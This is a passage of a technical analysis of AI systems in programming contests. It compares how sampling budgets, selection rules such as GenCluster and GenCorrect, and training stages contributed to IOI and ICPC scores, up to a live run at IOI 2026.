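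If the system had submitted one random sample for each problem, and each sample was correct with probability p, the chance of 11 correct first submissions would be p^11. This is 50% if p is 0.94 and 5% if p is 0.76, so without selection, the models must have been highly reliable on these problems. With selection, they could have been much less reliable. If only ten of 1,000 samples per problem were correct, but the selecting model picked one of those ten 94% of the time, the chance of 11 correct first submissions would again be about 50%.

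On Codeforces problem 1916 E, o3's first submission was correct although only six of its 1,162 samples were correct. Someone who saw only the submissions could not have told this problem apart from one that o3 almost always solved.

First-submission success also depends on how carefully a contestant checks a program before submitting it. According to the ICPC scoreboard, the University of Tokyo solved nine of its ten problems on the first submission, while St. Petersburg State University solved only four of its 11 that way. St. Petersburg still won because teams are ranked by the number of problems solved, and penalty minutes only break ties. Across all the teams, 887 of 1,877 submissions (47%) were correct, compared with 12 of OpenAI's 20.

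A user in the jonathanirvings discussion wondered whether a system could work out the hidden tests by making huge numbers of submissions and studying the verdicts. That would be impossible with only 20 submissions, especially as the ICPC reveals the type of failure but not the test that caused it. Another user counted 17 submissions for Gemini's ten solved problems. Google's account does not give this number, but if it is right, the seven rejected attempts would account for 140 of Gemini's 677 minutes.

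The nine submissions on the hardest problem are also weak evidence about generation quality. If each submission were an independent attempt with the same chance of success, the best estimate of that chance would be 11%, but a chance anywhere from about 0.6% to 31% would be reasonably consistent with a first success on the ninth attempt. The estimate would also be wrong if the system used the earlier rejections to write better programs, and OpenAI did not say whether it did.

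GPT-5 solved 11 of the problems and OpenAI has released it, so outsiders could partly explain the correct first submissions by measuring how often a single sample from GPT-5 solves each problem. They would need to use OpenAI's reasoning settings, which are unknown. A low success rate would suggest that the first submissions were correct mainly because of how OpenAI selected among samples, and a high rate would suggest that the model itself was the main reason.

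### Problems that took hours

The AtCoder algorithm final provides clearer evidence that additional compute helped. OpenAI's system solved three problems in the first two hours and the other two in the rest of the seven-hour contest. Psyho observed that the AI was past the stage of either finding a solution quickly or being completely helpless.

The late solutions show that the system benefited from using more compute. In the extra hours, it may have drawn more independent samples, reasoned for longer within each one, or learned from failed submissions, but Minaiev does not specify which in describing the harness.

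The problems that were hard for the system also differed from those that were hard for people. The system quickly solved problem C, which none of the finalists solved, but took about three hours to solve D. The time a system needs is therefore a better sign of how much compute a problem required than the number of people who solved it, though that time also depends on the hardware.

If the attempts are independent, tripling the hardware cuts the average time to a solution to a third. If the system needed an average of three hours for a problem like D, it would solve the problem within seven hours about 90% of the time. With a third of the hardware, the average would rise to nine hours, and the chance of success within the contest would fall to about 54%. The same model could therefore have solved five problems or four, depending on hardware that OpenAI has not described.

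### Equal time and unequal compute

All these systems had roughly the same time as the human contestants, but a company can run a separate copy of its model for every problem, or thousands of copies. In the jonathanirvings discussion, one user found it suspicious that OpenAI's system solved the very hard Problem C before some easier ones. Another replied that this would be normal if copies of the system worked on all the problems in parallel, which would also explain why some submissions came close together.

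AlphaCode's developers disclosed more about hardware. They simulated 7,500 chips, or 15,000 chip-hours over a two-hour contest. OpenAI and Google did not disclose enough to make the same calculation for their 2025 and 2026 entries.

Sakana AI, a smaller company, published the budget for its winning agent. In December 2025, the agent finished ahead of all 804 human participants in a four-hour AtCoder heuristic contest. It made 2,654 calls to GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Gemini 3 Pro Preview, both with high reasoning effort. The total cost was about $1,300, including about $1,000 for the model calls, or roughly 21 cents per call.

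If the agent had made its 4,773 calls one after another, each would have had to finish in three seconds. Calls with high reasoning effort usually take much longer, so the agent must have run many of them in parallel. The agent generated several programs at once, summarized what it had learned from their results, and used the summaries to write new programs.

This contest was open to ordinary participants, so the result is not directly comparable with OpenAI's at the World Tour Finals. It was the agent's first win after several contests, and its AtCoder rating put it only 66th among active users. Sakana AI credits the number of calls, built-in knowledge of the field and the agent's ability to learn from its own attempts, but says it does not yet know which parts of the design contributed most.

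## GenCluster: an open-weight gold medal at IOI 2025 with a published budget

In October 2025, Samadi and colleagues at NVIDIA reported a gold-medal score on the IOI 2025 problems using gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. They chose its submissions with a procedure they call GenCluster. With 50 submissions per problem, the system scored 446.75 points, which is 8.45 above the gold threshold and well below the 533.29 scored by OpenAI's own undisclosed system.

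Unlike OpenAI, the NVIDIA team reported how its score changed with the number of samples, how other selection rules scored on the same samples, and how many tokens the whole procedure used. The study (Samadi et al.) was published in July 2026 at ACL, a peer-reviewed conference on language processing. Like OpenAI with o3, the team tested its system after the olympiad, using the official graders. The medal is therefore weaker evidence than a live result, but the timing matters less for comparisons between selection rules.

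### From 5,000 programs to a ranked list

The researchers split the six problems into their 39 subtasks and gave the model a separate statement for each, as OpenAI had done for o1-ioi. gpt-oss-120b generated up to 5,000 C++ samples per subtask. The full budget was therefore 195,000 samples, an average of 32,500 per problem. The system discarded samples that contained no program or one that did not compile.

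To cluster the rest, the system generated test inputs as o1-ioi did. For each subtask, the model wrote 100 input generators and 100 validators, and the system collected 100 inputs that at least 75% of the validators accepted. It then clustered the programs by their outputs and dropped any cluster that produced an empty output, for example because its programs crashed.

Using more inputs separates right programs from wrong ones more reliably. Samadi and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which would be 1 if every cluster contained either only programs that reach the best score in the pool or only programs that don't. As the number of inputs increased from five to 100, F1 rose, staying between about 0.89 and 0.95. The number of clusters also rose, staying between about 450 and 650 per subtask, which made the clusters harder to rank.

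GenCluster ranks the clusters by their number of wins in a tournament. The program with the longest reasoning represents each cluster and plays ten games against randomly chosen opponents. In each game, the language model receives the problem statement and both programs, but not the reasoning that led to them. It reasons about whether each program is correct, gives each a score from 0 to 10 and picks a winner. The system varies which program comes first because language models used as judges tend to favour one position.

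For each subtask, the system goes down the ranking and submits one program from each cluster, again preferring long reasoning. If it reaches the end of the list, it starts again with the next program in each cluster. Like o1-ioi, it begins with the subtask that is usually the hardest and moves on once a program earns full marks there, but the model never sees the grader's verdicts. (GenCorrect, the later procedure of Ficek and colleagues, puts them in the prompt.)

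### How the score grew with the number of samples

Under the 50-submission limit, the score rose from 332.27 points with 50 samples per subtask to 446.75 with 5,000. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold steps, so the average gain per tenfold increase is

(446.75 − 332.27) / 2 ≈ 57 points

With 50 samples per subtask, the system was more than 100 points short of gold. A straight line between the two results on a logarithmic scale crosses the gold threshold at about 3,600 samples per subtask.

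Ficek and colleagues later gave gpt-oss-120b each complete problem instead of separate subtasks, and one sample per problem earned 40.7% of the available points on average, or about 244. The prompts differ, so this result doesn't lie on the same curve, but it suggests that six samples, one for each problem, could earn more than half of GenCluster's score, and that the other 194,994 samples and the tournament earned the rest.

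Extending the line to OpenAI's score gives

(533.29 − 446.75) / 57.2 ≈ 1.5 tenfold increases, or about 33 times as many samples

That would be 165,000 samples per subtask and more than six million in total. This assumes the curve stays straight, and there are good reasons to doubt that it will.

The score can keep growing at the same rate only if the model can earn enough of the remaining points about once in every 5,000 to 165,000 attempts. About half of the 86.54-point gap to OpenAI comes from problem M, where GenCluster scored 22.09 and OpenAI 65. More samples will help on M if gpt-oss-120b has a one in 50,000 chance of finding the missing idea, but not if it never finds it, and the scores so far fit both cases. For AlphaCode's 41B model, the last tenfold increase in samples brought less than half the gain of the previous one on the validation set.

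GenCluster also outscored OpenAI on problem T, 87.66 points to 75.29. The two systems were therefore strong on different problems, and more samples from gpt-oss-120b would not necessarily earn the points that OpenAI's models earned.

The limit of 50 submissions is another obstacle. Samadi and colleagues compared each submitted score with the score that perfect selection from the same samples would have achieved. The gap was modest for small pools and widened as the pools grew. Even the smallest pool required some selection, because 50 samples for each of six or seven subtasks make at least 300 programs per problem.

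For the full pool, they also checked how high the tournament had ranked a cluster containing the best program for each subtask:

| Position in the ranking | Subtasks with a best program there (of 39) |
|---|---|
| First cluster | 17 |
| Top 5 | 25 |
| Top 10 | 28 |
| Top 25 | 30 |
| Top 50 | 35 |

All the subtasks of a problem share 50 submissions, or about eight each if divided evenly. The top 50 clusters would be enough if each subtask had its own 50 submissions, but under the shared limit a program from the 30th cluster may never be submitted, although the best program for a hard subtask sometimes also solves the easier ones.

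### The same samples under seven selection rules

The researchers then fixed the pool at 5,000 samples per subtask and changed only the way the system chose its submissions:

| How the system chose 50 submissions per problem | Score |
|---|---|
| At random | 300.10 |
| Longest reasoning in the whole pool | 277.36 |
| Clusters ranked by size | 299.87 |
| Clusters ranked by majority vote | 314.22 |
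| Tournament, with a random program representing each cluster | 406.49 |
| Tournament, clusters ranked by average score from the judge | 441.11 |
| Tournament, clusters ranked by wins (GenCluster) | 446.75 |

Only the last two rules reach gold, both by less than ten points. Each result comes from one pool and one contest, so a difference of a few points, such as the one between these two rules, could be chance. The gap of more than 130 points between the full tournament and the majority vote is much harder to attribute to chance.

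The size of the pool doesn't change the average score of random selection, so random submissions would also score about 300 with 50 samples per subtask. GenCluster scored 332 with 50 samples, about 32 points more than random selection, and its advantage grew to 147 points with 5,000. The additional 114 points required both the larger pool and a way to find the good programs in it.

For o1-ioi, OpenAI's hand-built strategy recovered about 28% of the possible gain between random and perfect selection. Samadi and colleagues' figures allow a lower bound for GenCluster. Perfect selection can't score more than 600, so the tournament recovered at least

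(446.75 − 300.10) / (600 − 300.10) ≈ 49%

of the possible gain. The contests and models differ, and the random score may come from a single draw, but the tournament seems to have selected better than o1-ioi's formula did.

### Why counting programs failed

Ranking clusters by size did no better than random selection, although it had worked best for AlphaCode. This ranking relies on correct programs being common enough to form large clusters, but on a hard IOI subtask they can be very rare.

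If one sample in 1,000 is correct, a pool of 5,000 contains a cluster of about five correct programs. If 5% of the samples make the same mistake, such as using a greedy rule that usually works, they form a cluster of 250. The average cluster in Samadi and colleagues' tests had between 7 and 12 programs, so the correct cluster would be smaller than average.

AlphaCode also removed programs that failed the example tests before clustering the rest. Samadi and colleagues describe no such filter, so their large clusters may include programs that fail the example tests.

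The majority vote works with single outputs. For each test input, the system counts how many programs produced each output, and a cluster's total is the sum of the counts for its own outputs:

total = Σ over inputs of (number of programs in the pool with the same output on that input)

A small cluster can do well under this rule if it agrees with most programs on most inputs, which may explain why the rule gained 14 points over ranking by size. But on the inputs that matter most, where the common mistake gives a wrong answer, programs with that mistake outnumber correct ones, so their cluster ends up ahead.

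A cluster's size doesn't affect its result in the tournament. A cluster of five programs plays as many games as a cluster of 250, and the judge compares two programs on their merits. The judge has to recognize the correct program more often than not, even if it couldn't reliably write one.

Even with a fairly good judge, ten games per cluster leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose the judge prefers a correct program to a wrong one 80% of the time and chooses at random between two wrong ones. A correct cluster then wins eight of its ten games on average. A wrong cluster wins about five, but about 5.5% of wrong clusters win at least eight by luck. With 600 clusters, about 33 wrong ones would do this, so the correct one could easily end up behind 20 or 30 of them.

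In the researchers' tests, the final score improved clearly between one game per cluster and ten, then largely levelled off up to 30. More games would correct random errors, so the judge probably makes some mistakes repeatedly, such as overlooking the same flaw each time it reads a program. More games would not correct these mistakes, so reducing them would require a better judge.

### Long reasoning as a selection rule

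*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports that OpenAI chose o3's 50 submissions per problem by taking the samples with the most test-time compute. The table also includes a test of this rule on gpt-oss-120b. Choosing the samples with the longest reasoning scored 277.36, about 23 points less than choosing at random.

The longest samples in the whole pool may mostly come from attempts where the model got stuck, and many may repeat the same wrong approach. Random selection at least spreads the submissions over different approaches.

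GenCluster scored 446.75 when the program with the longest reasoning represented each cluster in the tournament, compared with 406.49 when representatives were chosen at random. Samadi and colleagues take this as a sign that longer reasoning goes with correctness among programs that behave alike. Programs in the same cluster gave the same outputs on 100 inputs, so the comparison no longer mixes samples that are stuck with samples that are nearly finished. The remaining differences may be in speed or in rare special cases, and longer reasoning may have helped with both.

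Another possible explanation for the 40 points is the choice of program that the judge read. This was the only difference between the two versions, since both used a preference for long reasoning to choose which program to submit from a cluster. When the judge read a randomly chosen program, it could reject a cluster because that program was poor, leaving a better one in the same cluster unsubmitted. Showing the judge the program with the longest reasoning means that it evaluates the one the system would submit first.

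The rule may still have helped o3, because OpenAI gave it complete problems and its short samples may have attempted only easy subtasks. In the NVIDIA test, every sample had a particular subtask to solve.

### Four models and their token limits

Samadi and colleagues chose gpt-oss-120b after testing four open-weight models with unlimited submissions. The others were the smaller gpt-oss-20b, DeepSeek-R1-0528 (an updated DeepSeek-R1), and Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking from the Chinese company Alibaba. Only gpt-oss-120b reached the gold threshold with 5,000 samples per subtask. Unlimited submissions give the highest score that any selection method could get from the same samples, so no method could have won gold with the samples from the other three models.

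The ranking of the models depended on the number of samples. The Qwen model scored higher than gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-R1-0528 with small pools, but its score grew more slowly as the pools got larger. Both gpt-oss models gained the most from additional samples. A test with 50 samples would therefore have been a misleading guide to which model to use with 5,000. The scores for 50 and 1,000 samples are averages over 20 random selections from the same pool, but the score for 5,000 uses the whole pool once, so its margin of error is unknown.

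The models' ranking also depended on how long they could reason. The researchers repeated the comparison with different limits on sample length, starting at 16,000 tokens. DeepSeek-R1-0528 and the Qwen model were ahead at short limits, and the gpt-oss models overtook them only at longer ones. The two gpt-oss models and DeepSeek kept improving up to their maximum lengths, about 120,000 tokens for gpt-oss and 64,000 for DeepSeek, while Qwen stopped improving at about 48,000.

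For gpt-oss-120b, the number of samples and their length both mattered. With a fixed token budget, a system can generate more samples only by making them shorter on average. Capping each sample at 16,000 tokens would allow more samples, but some of the hardest subtasks may need longer reasoning.

### What the medal cost in tokens

At the full budget, gpt-oss-120b generated 7.3 billion tokens to write the programs, an average of about 37,000 for each of the 195,000 samples. It generated another 7.3 billion or so to rank the programs.

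GenCluster's reasoning model generated about 1.2 billion tokens per problem before ranking, in 32,500 samples. A million AlphaCode samples of the maximum length contain 768 million tokens, so GenCluster's search used more tokens but produced about 30 times fewer programs.

The tournament had roughly 600 clusters per subtask, with ten games each. That makes 3,000 games per subtask if a game counts for both opponents, or 6,000 if each cluster has ten games of its own. Each game therefore used between about 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. Even the lower figure is nearly as many as it took to write a program.

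The tournament was a better use of tokens than generating more samples. It scored 147 points more than random selection on the same samples. Using its 7.3 billion tokens to generate another 5,000 samples per subtask would not have improved random selection's score. Even if running the tournament took no tokens, doubling the samples would have added only about 17 points at the average rate of the curve.

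A system would have to generate about 400,000 tokens per second to produce all 14.6 billion within the ten hours of an olympiad. That requires many chips working in parallel, so although the open weights let others check the result, doing so is expensive.

### DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale: 500 samples per problem

In December 2025, DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind DeepSeek-R1, reported a higher score with far fewer samples. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), its open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 492 points on the 2025 IOI problems, which would have placed it tenth. DeepSeek trained the experimental model only on reasoning data and reduced the penalty for long answers during reinforcement learning, but did not train it specifically for the contests.

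DeepSeek drew 500 samples per problem, each with at most 128,000 tokens and without tools. It discarded samples that exceeded the length limit or whose programs failed the example tests. Another of its models, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, then removed samples that contained a refusal or a statement that the model could not solve the problem. Of the remaining samples, DeepSeek submitted the 50 with the longest reasoning.

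DeepSeek's last step is to choose the longest samples, a rule that did worse than random selection on gpt-oss-120b. DeepSeek's filters may help by removing samples that reach the length limit or give up after a long search, which would otherwise be among the longest. But DeepSeek reported no score for random submissions or for the rule without the filters, so the filters' effect is unknown.

These are the two systems' scores, assuming that DeepSeek lists the problems in contest order:

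| System | S | T | W | F | M | O | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenCluster | 100 | 87.66 | 72 | 82 | 22.09 | 83 | 446.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 100 | 82 | 72 | 100 | 55 | 83 | 492 |

DeepSeek's model scored 33 points more than GenCluster on M and 18 more on F, but about six fewer on T. Most of its lead comes from M, where GenCluster did worst despite generating tens of thousands of samples.

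DeepSeek's model most likely scored higher because it generated better programs. Linear interpolation between GenCluster's two results gives about 390 points at 500 samples per subtask. DeepSeek's model scored 492, about 100 more, with 500 samples for a whole problem and no tournament. Selection can only choose from the programs in the pool, so the pools of 500 must have contained programs good enough to earn that score.

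However, its samples were long. In DeepSeek's own Codeforces test, Speciale averaged 77,000 tokens per answer and had a rating of 2,701. The standard DeepSeek-V3.2, which had a stricter length penalty, averaged 42,000 tokens and reached 2,386, so part of Speciale's advantage over it may come from using more tokens per sample. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro had almost the same rating as Speciale, 2,708, with 22,000 tokens.

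If its 3,000 IOI samples were as long as those on Codeforces, they would total about 230 million tokens, roughly 1/32 of what GenCluster used to write its programs. At the maximum length, they would total 384 million, about 1/19.

DeepSeek's saving in arithmetic operations is smaller because its model is larger, activating about 37 billion parameters for each token, compared with about 5 billion for gpt-oss-120b. Assuming two operations per active parameter for each token, DeepSeek used about a quarter of the operations that GenCluster used to generate programs, or an eighth if the tournament is included. These estimates leave out the extra computation that long texts require. The comparison depends heavily on the unit, since DeepSeek used 65 times fewer samples and about 32 times fewer tokens to generate its programs.

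A later NVIDIA model reached gold with feedback from the grader. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes generating 40 samples per round, for up to 50 rounds per subtask, with the verdicts from earlier rounds included in the prompt. The model scored 439.28 within 2,000 samples, almost one point above the gold threshold. The report also gives a score of 507.66 within 5,000 samples, but at 40 per round that would take 125 rounds, which exceeds the stated limit of 50.

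On the 2025 ICPC World Finals problems, both models solved ten of 12. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* used up to 1,000 samples per problem and needed more than 100 submissions for two of the problems, A and I. DeepSeek drew 32 samples per problem and applied the same filters as at the IOI. Its model solved seven problems on the first submission, including I, and needed 14 submissions for all ten. DeepSeek ranks the model second among the teams. The University of Tokyo also solved ten, so that rank depends on penalty time, but DeepSeek reports only the number of submissions, not the solve times.

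## Nemotron-CC: gains from training and from search measured in one system

GenCluster's developers varied the selection rule and left the model unchanged. In September 2026, five of them published a study that also varied the training. Ficek and colleagues trained a model for contest problems in stages and scored it on the six problems of IOI 2025, with one sample per problem and with many. Their study is the most direct measurement so far of how much of a gold-medal score comes from training and how much from search when the model is used.

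Nemotron-CC starts from two NVIDIA models. Nemotron-3-Nano has 30 billion parameters and activates 3 billion of them for each token, while Nemotron-3-Ultra has 550 billion and activates 55 billion. Their specialised versions are Nano-CC and Ultra-CC.

### Training on a stronger model's solutions

The training set has 22,000 problems from two decades of regional and international contests and from online platforms. The researchers kept a problem only if known correct solutions earned the expected score and known wrong ones failed. They excluded problems from IOI 2025, ICPC 2025 and LiveCodeBench Pro, along with any duplicates of them.

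The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce examples. The teacher, a stronger model called DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote 1.2 million solutions with full reasoning for Nano and 477,642 for Ultra, with more attempts at the harder problems. In some examples the teacher improves an earlier solution, as the trained models later have to do between rounds of submissions. Nano trained on its examples three times and Ultra once.

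The second stage was reinforcement learning, for Nano only, because Ultra would have needed too much compute. In each step, Nano wrote 16 samples for each of 64 problems. A sample earned a reward r of 1 for full marks and 0 for anything less, and the training compared it with the others in its group:

advantage of sample i = r_i − (average reward of the other 15 samples)

If one sample out of 16 is correct, its advantage is 1 and each of the others gets −1/15. If all 16 fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. When each sample succeeds with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is

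1 − p^16 − (1 − p)^16

This is almost 100% for p = 50%, 15% for p = 1% and 1.6% for p = 0.1%. This kind of reinforcement learning therefore improves the model mainly on problems it already solves sometimes.

### How GenCorrect uses 50 submissions

The search procedure, GenCorrect, runs for up to five rounds. In each round, the model writes up to 200 samples for a problem and the system submits ten of them. Their scores then go into the prompt for the next round. GenCluster split the problems into subtasks and drew 5,000 samples for each, or 195,000 in all. GenCorrect gives the model the whole problem and lets it choose a subtask, so five rounds on six problems take at most 6,000 samples.

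To choose the ten, the system discards programs that do not compile and compares the text of the others. The similarity sim(c, z) of two programs depends on the short runs of code they have in common. The system begins with the program that ranks highest under a simple quality rule. With C as the set of programs already chosen, it then repeatedly adds

c_next = argmax over c not in C of (min over z in C of [1 − sim(c, z)])

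The system next adds the candidate that differs most from its closest match in C, the set of programs already chosen. Suppose C contains two programs. A candidate with similarities of 0.9 and 0.2 to them is at distance 0.1 from the closer one, and a candidate with similarities of 0.5 and 0.5 is at distance 0.5, so the system adds the second candidate. After ten choices, the system groups each remaining program with the chosen program it most resembles and submits the highest-ranked program from each of the ten groups.

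The quality rule ranks code first by whether it has the usual parts of a complete C++ program, then by length, with longer code ranked higher, and then by whether several samples produced identical code. The usual parts include a main function and input and output commands, but for IOI problems the model is instructed to leave both out because the organisers' code supplies them. The rule does not test whether a program is correct, and Ficek and colleagues do not describe running the example tests at this point, so the system leaves nearly all the checking to the official grader.

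The system keeps the best score so far on each subtask. If s_t(c) is what program c earns on subtask t, and S_r is the set of programs submitted in round r, then

A_r(t) = max(A_{r−1}(t), max over c in S_r of s_t(c)), with A_0(t) = 0

Suppose a problem has subtasks worth 30 and 70 points. If one program in the first round earns 30 and 10 points and another earns 0 and 40, A_1 is (30, 40), and only 30 points on the second subtask are missing. The next prompt contains these totals, the best program of the round, three others that complement it, and an instruction to target a subtask that still has points missing. GenCorrect passes on only the scores, not the grader's reports of how a program failed, so it leaves some of the permitted feedback unused.

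### What training and sampling each added

These are the average scores on IOI 2025, out of 600. The middle column assumes perfect selection, which would take 200 submissions per problem, four times the number allowed.

| Model | One sample (Score@1) | 200 samples (Score@200) | GenCorrect, 50 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 130 | 272 | not given |
| after supervised fine-tuning | 280 | not given | not given |
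| after reinforcement learning (Nano-CC) | 291 | 461 | 468 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 273 | below 461 | not given |
| after supervised fine-tuning (Ultra-CC) | 304 | 505 | 502 |

For the small model, fine-tuning added 150 points and reinforcement learning added 11. Counted this way, training contributed 161 points, slightly less than the 177 from search with GenCorrect.

The split between training and sampling depends on which is counted first. Before any of this training, taking 200 samples raised Nano's score from 130 to 272, a gain of 142 points, and training then added 189 to reach 461. If training is counted first, it adds 161 points and the 200 samples add 170. The 28-point difference is a joint gain, because the trained model gains more from extra samples. Averaging the two orders gives training 175 points (53%) and sampling 156 (47%).

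The training also raised the gain from each tenfold increase in samples, from about 62 points to about 74. AlphaCode's five changes to fine-tuning did not have this effect, and together they improved results about as much as taking 30 times as many samples. The gain from Nano-CC's training is much larger. One sample from Nano-CC scores more than the best of 200 from the original Nano. If the original Nano's score kept rising at the same rate, it would need about 400 samples to match that one.

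The table counts samples, not tokens, though, and Ficek and colleagues don't say how long Nano's samples were before and after training. The teacher's samples averaged 120,456 tokens on IOI 2025. If Nano learned to reason at similar length, some of the 150 points gained from fine-tuning come from using more compute on each sample.

The score before fine-tuning also reflects earlier training, because Nemotron-3-Nano was already a reasoning model. The teacher, which averages about 332 points with one sample, had itself been through a long training. Fine-tuning closed about three quarters of the gap between the two models' scores. The measurement therefore shows how little compute a small model needs to acquire skill from a larger one, but not what it took to produce that skill in the first place.

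For the same reason, the 11 points from reinforcement learning are weak evidence about the method in general. The researchers used the model from step 39, after about 40,000 samples. On the original Nano, without fine-tuning, 30 steps of reinforcement learning raised the score from 130 to about 149. The researchers suggest that the gains were small because the fine-tuned model was already strong, and because a single verdict at the end of up to 255,000 tokens gives the model little information about which part of its reasoning went wrong.

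The larger model gained less from training, 31 points, but it started from 273, almost exactly what the original Nano reaches with 200 samples and perfect selection. If the samples are equally long, the small model needs about 11 times as many arithmetic operations as the larger one to reach this score, as well as 200 submissions per problem. After training, one sample from Nano-CC beats one from the original Ultra with about an eighteenth of the operations per token.

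Ultra-CC leads Nano-CC by about 13 points with one sample per problem and by 44 points with 200. A comparison using only single samples would therefore miss most of the larger model's advantage in a contest that allows many attempts.

### What the feedback rounds added

After the first round of GenCorrect, Nano-CC averaged 360.6 points and Ultra-CC 343.9. After the fifth, they averaged 468.2 and 502.0. Nano-CC passed the gold threshold of 438.3 in the fourth round and Ultra-CC in the third.

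Each further round adds new samples and ten more submissions as well as feedback, and Ficek and colleagues report no run without the feedback. A rough estimate assumes that Score@k rises linearly with the logarithm of k between one sample and 200. On that assumption, submitting 50 random samples would score about 417 for Nano-CC and 452 for Ultra-CC. GenCorrect scored about 50 points more with each model, using the same number of submissions but up to 20 times as many samples.

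By the same estimate, ten random samples would score about 365 for Nano-CC and 391 for Ultra-CC, compared with 361 and 344 in the actual first round, where the system chose ten programs for their variety. Choosing for variety thus seems to have done no better than chance with the small model and worse with the large one, perhaps because the program least like the others is simply a strange one. If the true curve flattens towards 200 samples, as AlphaCode's did near a million, random samples would score higher than these estimates, and GenCorrect's advantage would be smaller.

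Ultra-CC gained 158 points between the first round and the fifth, and Nano-CC gained 108. Ficek and colleagues attribute the difference to a stronger pool of samples and better use of feedback. But if the first selection lowered Ultra-CC's score by almost 50 points, later rounds could recover those points with ordinary programs, and the two models may have benefited about equally from the grader's feedback.

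On the ICPC 2025 problems, which are judged only as pass or fail, the gains stopped sooner. With one sample per problem, Nano-CC solved an average of 6.1 of the 12 problems and Ultra-CC solved 6.9. The first round of GenCorrect raised these averages to 8.6 and 9.0. Nano-CC began to level off after the third round and finished at 9.4, while Ultra-CC reached 9.6 after two rounds and stayed there. The fourth-place team, the last to receive gold, solved nine.

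Ficek and colleagues suggest that pass-or-fail verdicts give the model less information than subtask scores. This is plausible because a rejection carries almost no information when 99 out of 100 programs fail anyway. Another reason may be that the last two or three problems are too hard for these models, with or without feedback. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think also solved only ten problems. Telling the two explanations apart would require an experiment that hid the subtask scores at the IOI.

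Submitting ten programs per round would also add penalty time in a real ICPC contest. If the tenth is the first correct one, the nine rejections before it add 180 minutes. Ficek and colleagues count only solved problems, so their comparison with the fourth-place team leaves out penalty time, which ICPC uses to break ties.

### Nemotron-Cascade 2 and its predecessor

Another NVIDIA team had already used the grader's verdicts in this way. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter model that wrote 20 samples per round for up to 50 rounds and scored 343.37 on IOI 2025, a silver medal. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* reports a score of 439.28 from a new model that activates 3 billion parameters and wrote 40 samples per round. The model and the number of samples both changed, so the 96-point gain can't be credited to either alone.

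The Cascade 2 model's total budget is also uncertain, because the paper does not make clear whether the limit of 2,000 samples applies to each problem or to each of the 39 subtasks. The total is at most 12,000 samples if the limit applies to each problem and 78,000 if it applies to each subtask.

Besides the earlier verdicts, each round's prompt included ideas from subtasks of the same problem that the model had already solved or scored well on. This worked best on the second problem, where contestants must design and tune a heuristic, and the model earned over 86 points within five rounds, or 200 samples. It earned only 39 points on the first problem, which both GenCluster and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale solved completely. Full marks there would have brought its total to about 500.

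The Cascade 2 model and Nano-CC share the same pretrained network and activate the same number of parameters, so they allow a fairly clean comparison of training. In tests by Ficek and colleagues, with one sample per problem, the Cascade 2 model earned 37.2% of the IOI 2025 points and Nano-CC earned 48.5%. Search reduced this gap from 68 points to 29, though the two models used different search procedures and budgets.

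*Nemotron-Cascade 2* also tests how much access to tools improves a model's scores. In the dispute over o4-mini's rating, researchers had conjectured that tools added up to 400 points, but there was no such test. On 40 Codeforces rounds from 2025, the Nemotron model's rating was 2,320 without tools and 2,345 with up to 100 calls to a Python interpreter. On the medium problems of LiveCodeBench Pro from April to July 2025, tools raised the share solved with a single sample from 27.6% to 36.8%. The rating gain was much less than 400 points, though a model with more training in the use of tools might gain more.

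### How far single samples have come

Ficek and colleagues tested ten models with one sample per problem, all under the same conditions. These are nine of them:

| Model | IOI 2025, share of points | LiveCodeBench Pro, share solved | ICPC 2025, share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 21.7% | 17.6% | 16.9% |
| Cascade 2 model | 37.2% | 45.6% | 42.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 40.7% | 66.4% | 45.8% |
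| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 45.5% | 72.6% | 54.0% |
| Nano-CC | 48.5% | 71.6% | 51.0% |
| Ultra-CC | 50.7% | 74.5% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.3% | 69.5% | 65.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 56.8% | 78.2% | 69.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.0% | 83.8% | 65.7% |

GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from 2026, averages 396 points with one sample for each of the six problems, 42 points short of gold. On the curve Samadi and colleagues measured for GenCluster, gpt-oss-120b needs about 650 samples per subtask to match that score, or about 25,000 in total, plus a tournament to choose among them. If GLM-5.2 gained from extra samples at the same rate as Nano-CC, four samples per problem would be enough for gold.

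GLM-5.2's samples average 85,927 tokens on these problems, more than twice the roughly 37,000 that gpt-oss-120b wrote for GenCluster. But length alone doesn't explain the ranking, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote 40% more tokens than GLM-5.2 and scored 64 points lower.

Another reason for caution is that the IOI 2025 problems and their solutions had been online for months when the newest models appeared. Ficek and colleagues could keep the problems and solutions out of their own training data but not out of other developers'. The 2026 olympiad offered problems that no model could have seen.

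### The live run at IOI 2026

The 2026 olympiad took place in Tashkent from 9 to 15 August. Xu Qiwen of China won with 498.27 points, according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). *IOI 2026* (Zhong, 2026) lists 375 contestants. During the two contest days, Ficek and colleagues ran a version of Ultra-CC on the same problems, with five hours per day, 50 submissions per problem and no internet access. It scored 535.4, which is 37 points more than Xu and 174 above the gold threshold. Ficek and colleagues say that no AI system had previously outscored the best human on an IOI problem set.

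One of three changes to Nemotron-CC tested on IOI 2025 was a new teacher, GLM-5.2. With the same student model, this change raised the average score with one sample from 304 points to 356 and shortened the samples by 6%.

They then stored the model's parameters in a 4-bit number format and had it predict several tokens at a time. Each chip's output rose from 199 to 737 tokens per second, but the average score for one sample fell by 40 points. At Ultra-CC's measured rate of gain, 3.7 times as many samples would add about 50 points under perfect selection, roughly offsetting the loss.

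The third change came in the last round, when the model wrote 1,000 programs per problem instead of 200. To choose the final ten submissions, the system ran every program on 100 generated inputs and ranked the results with a scoring script the model wrote for that problem. This resembles o1-ioi's 2024 procedure, except that the model also wrote the scoring rule.

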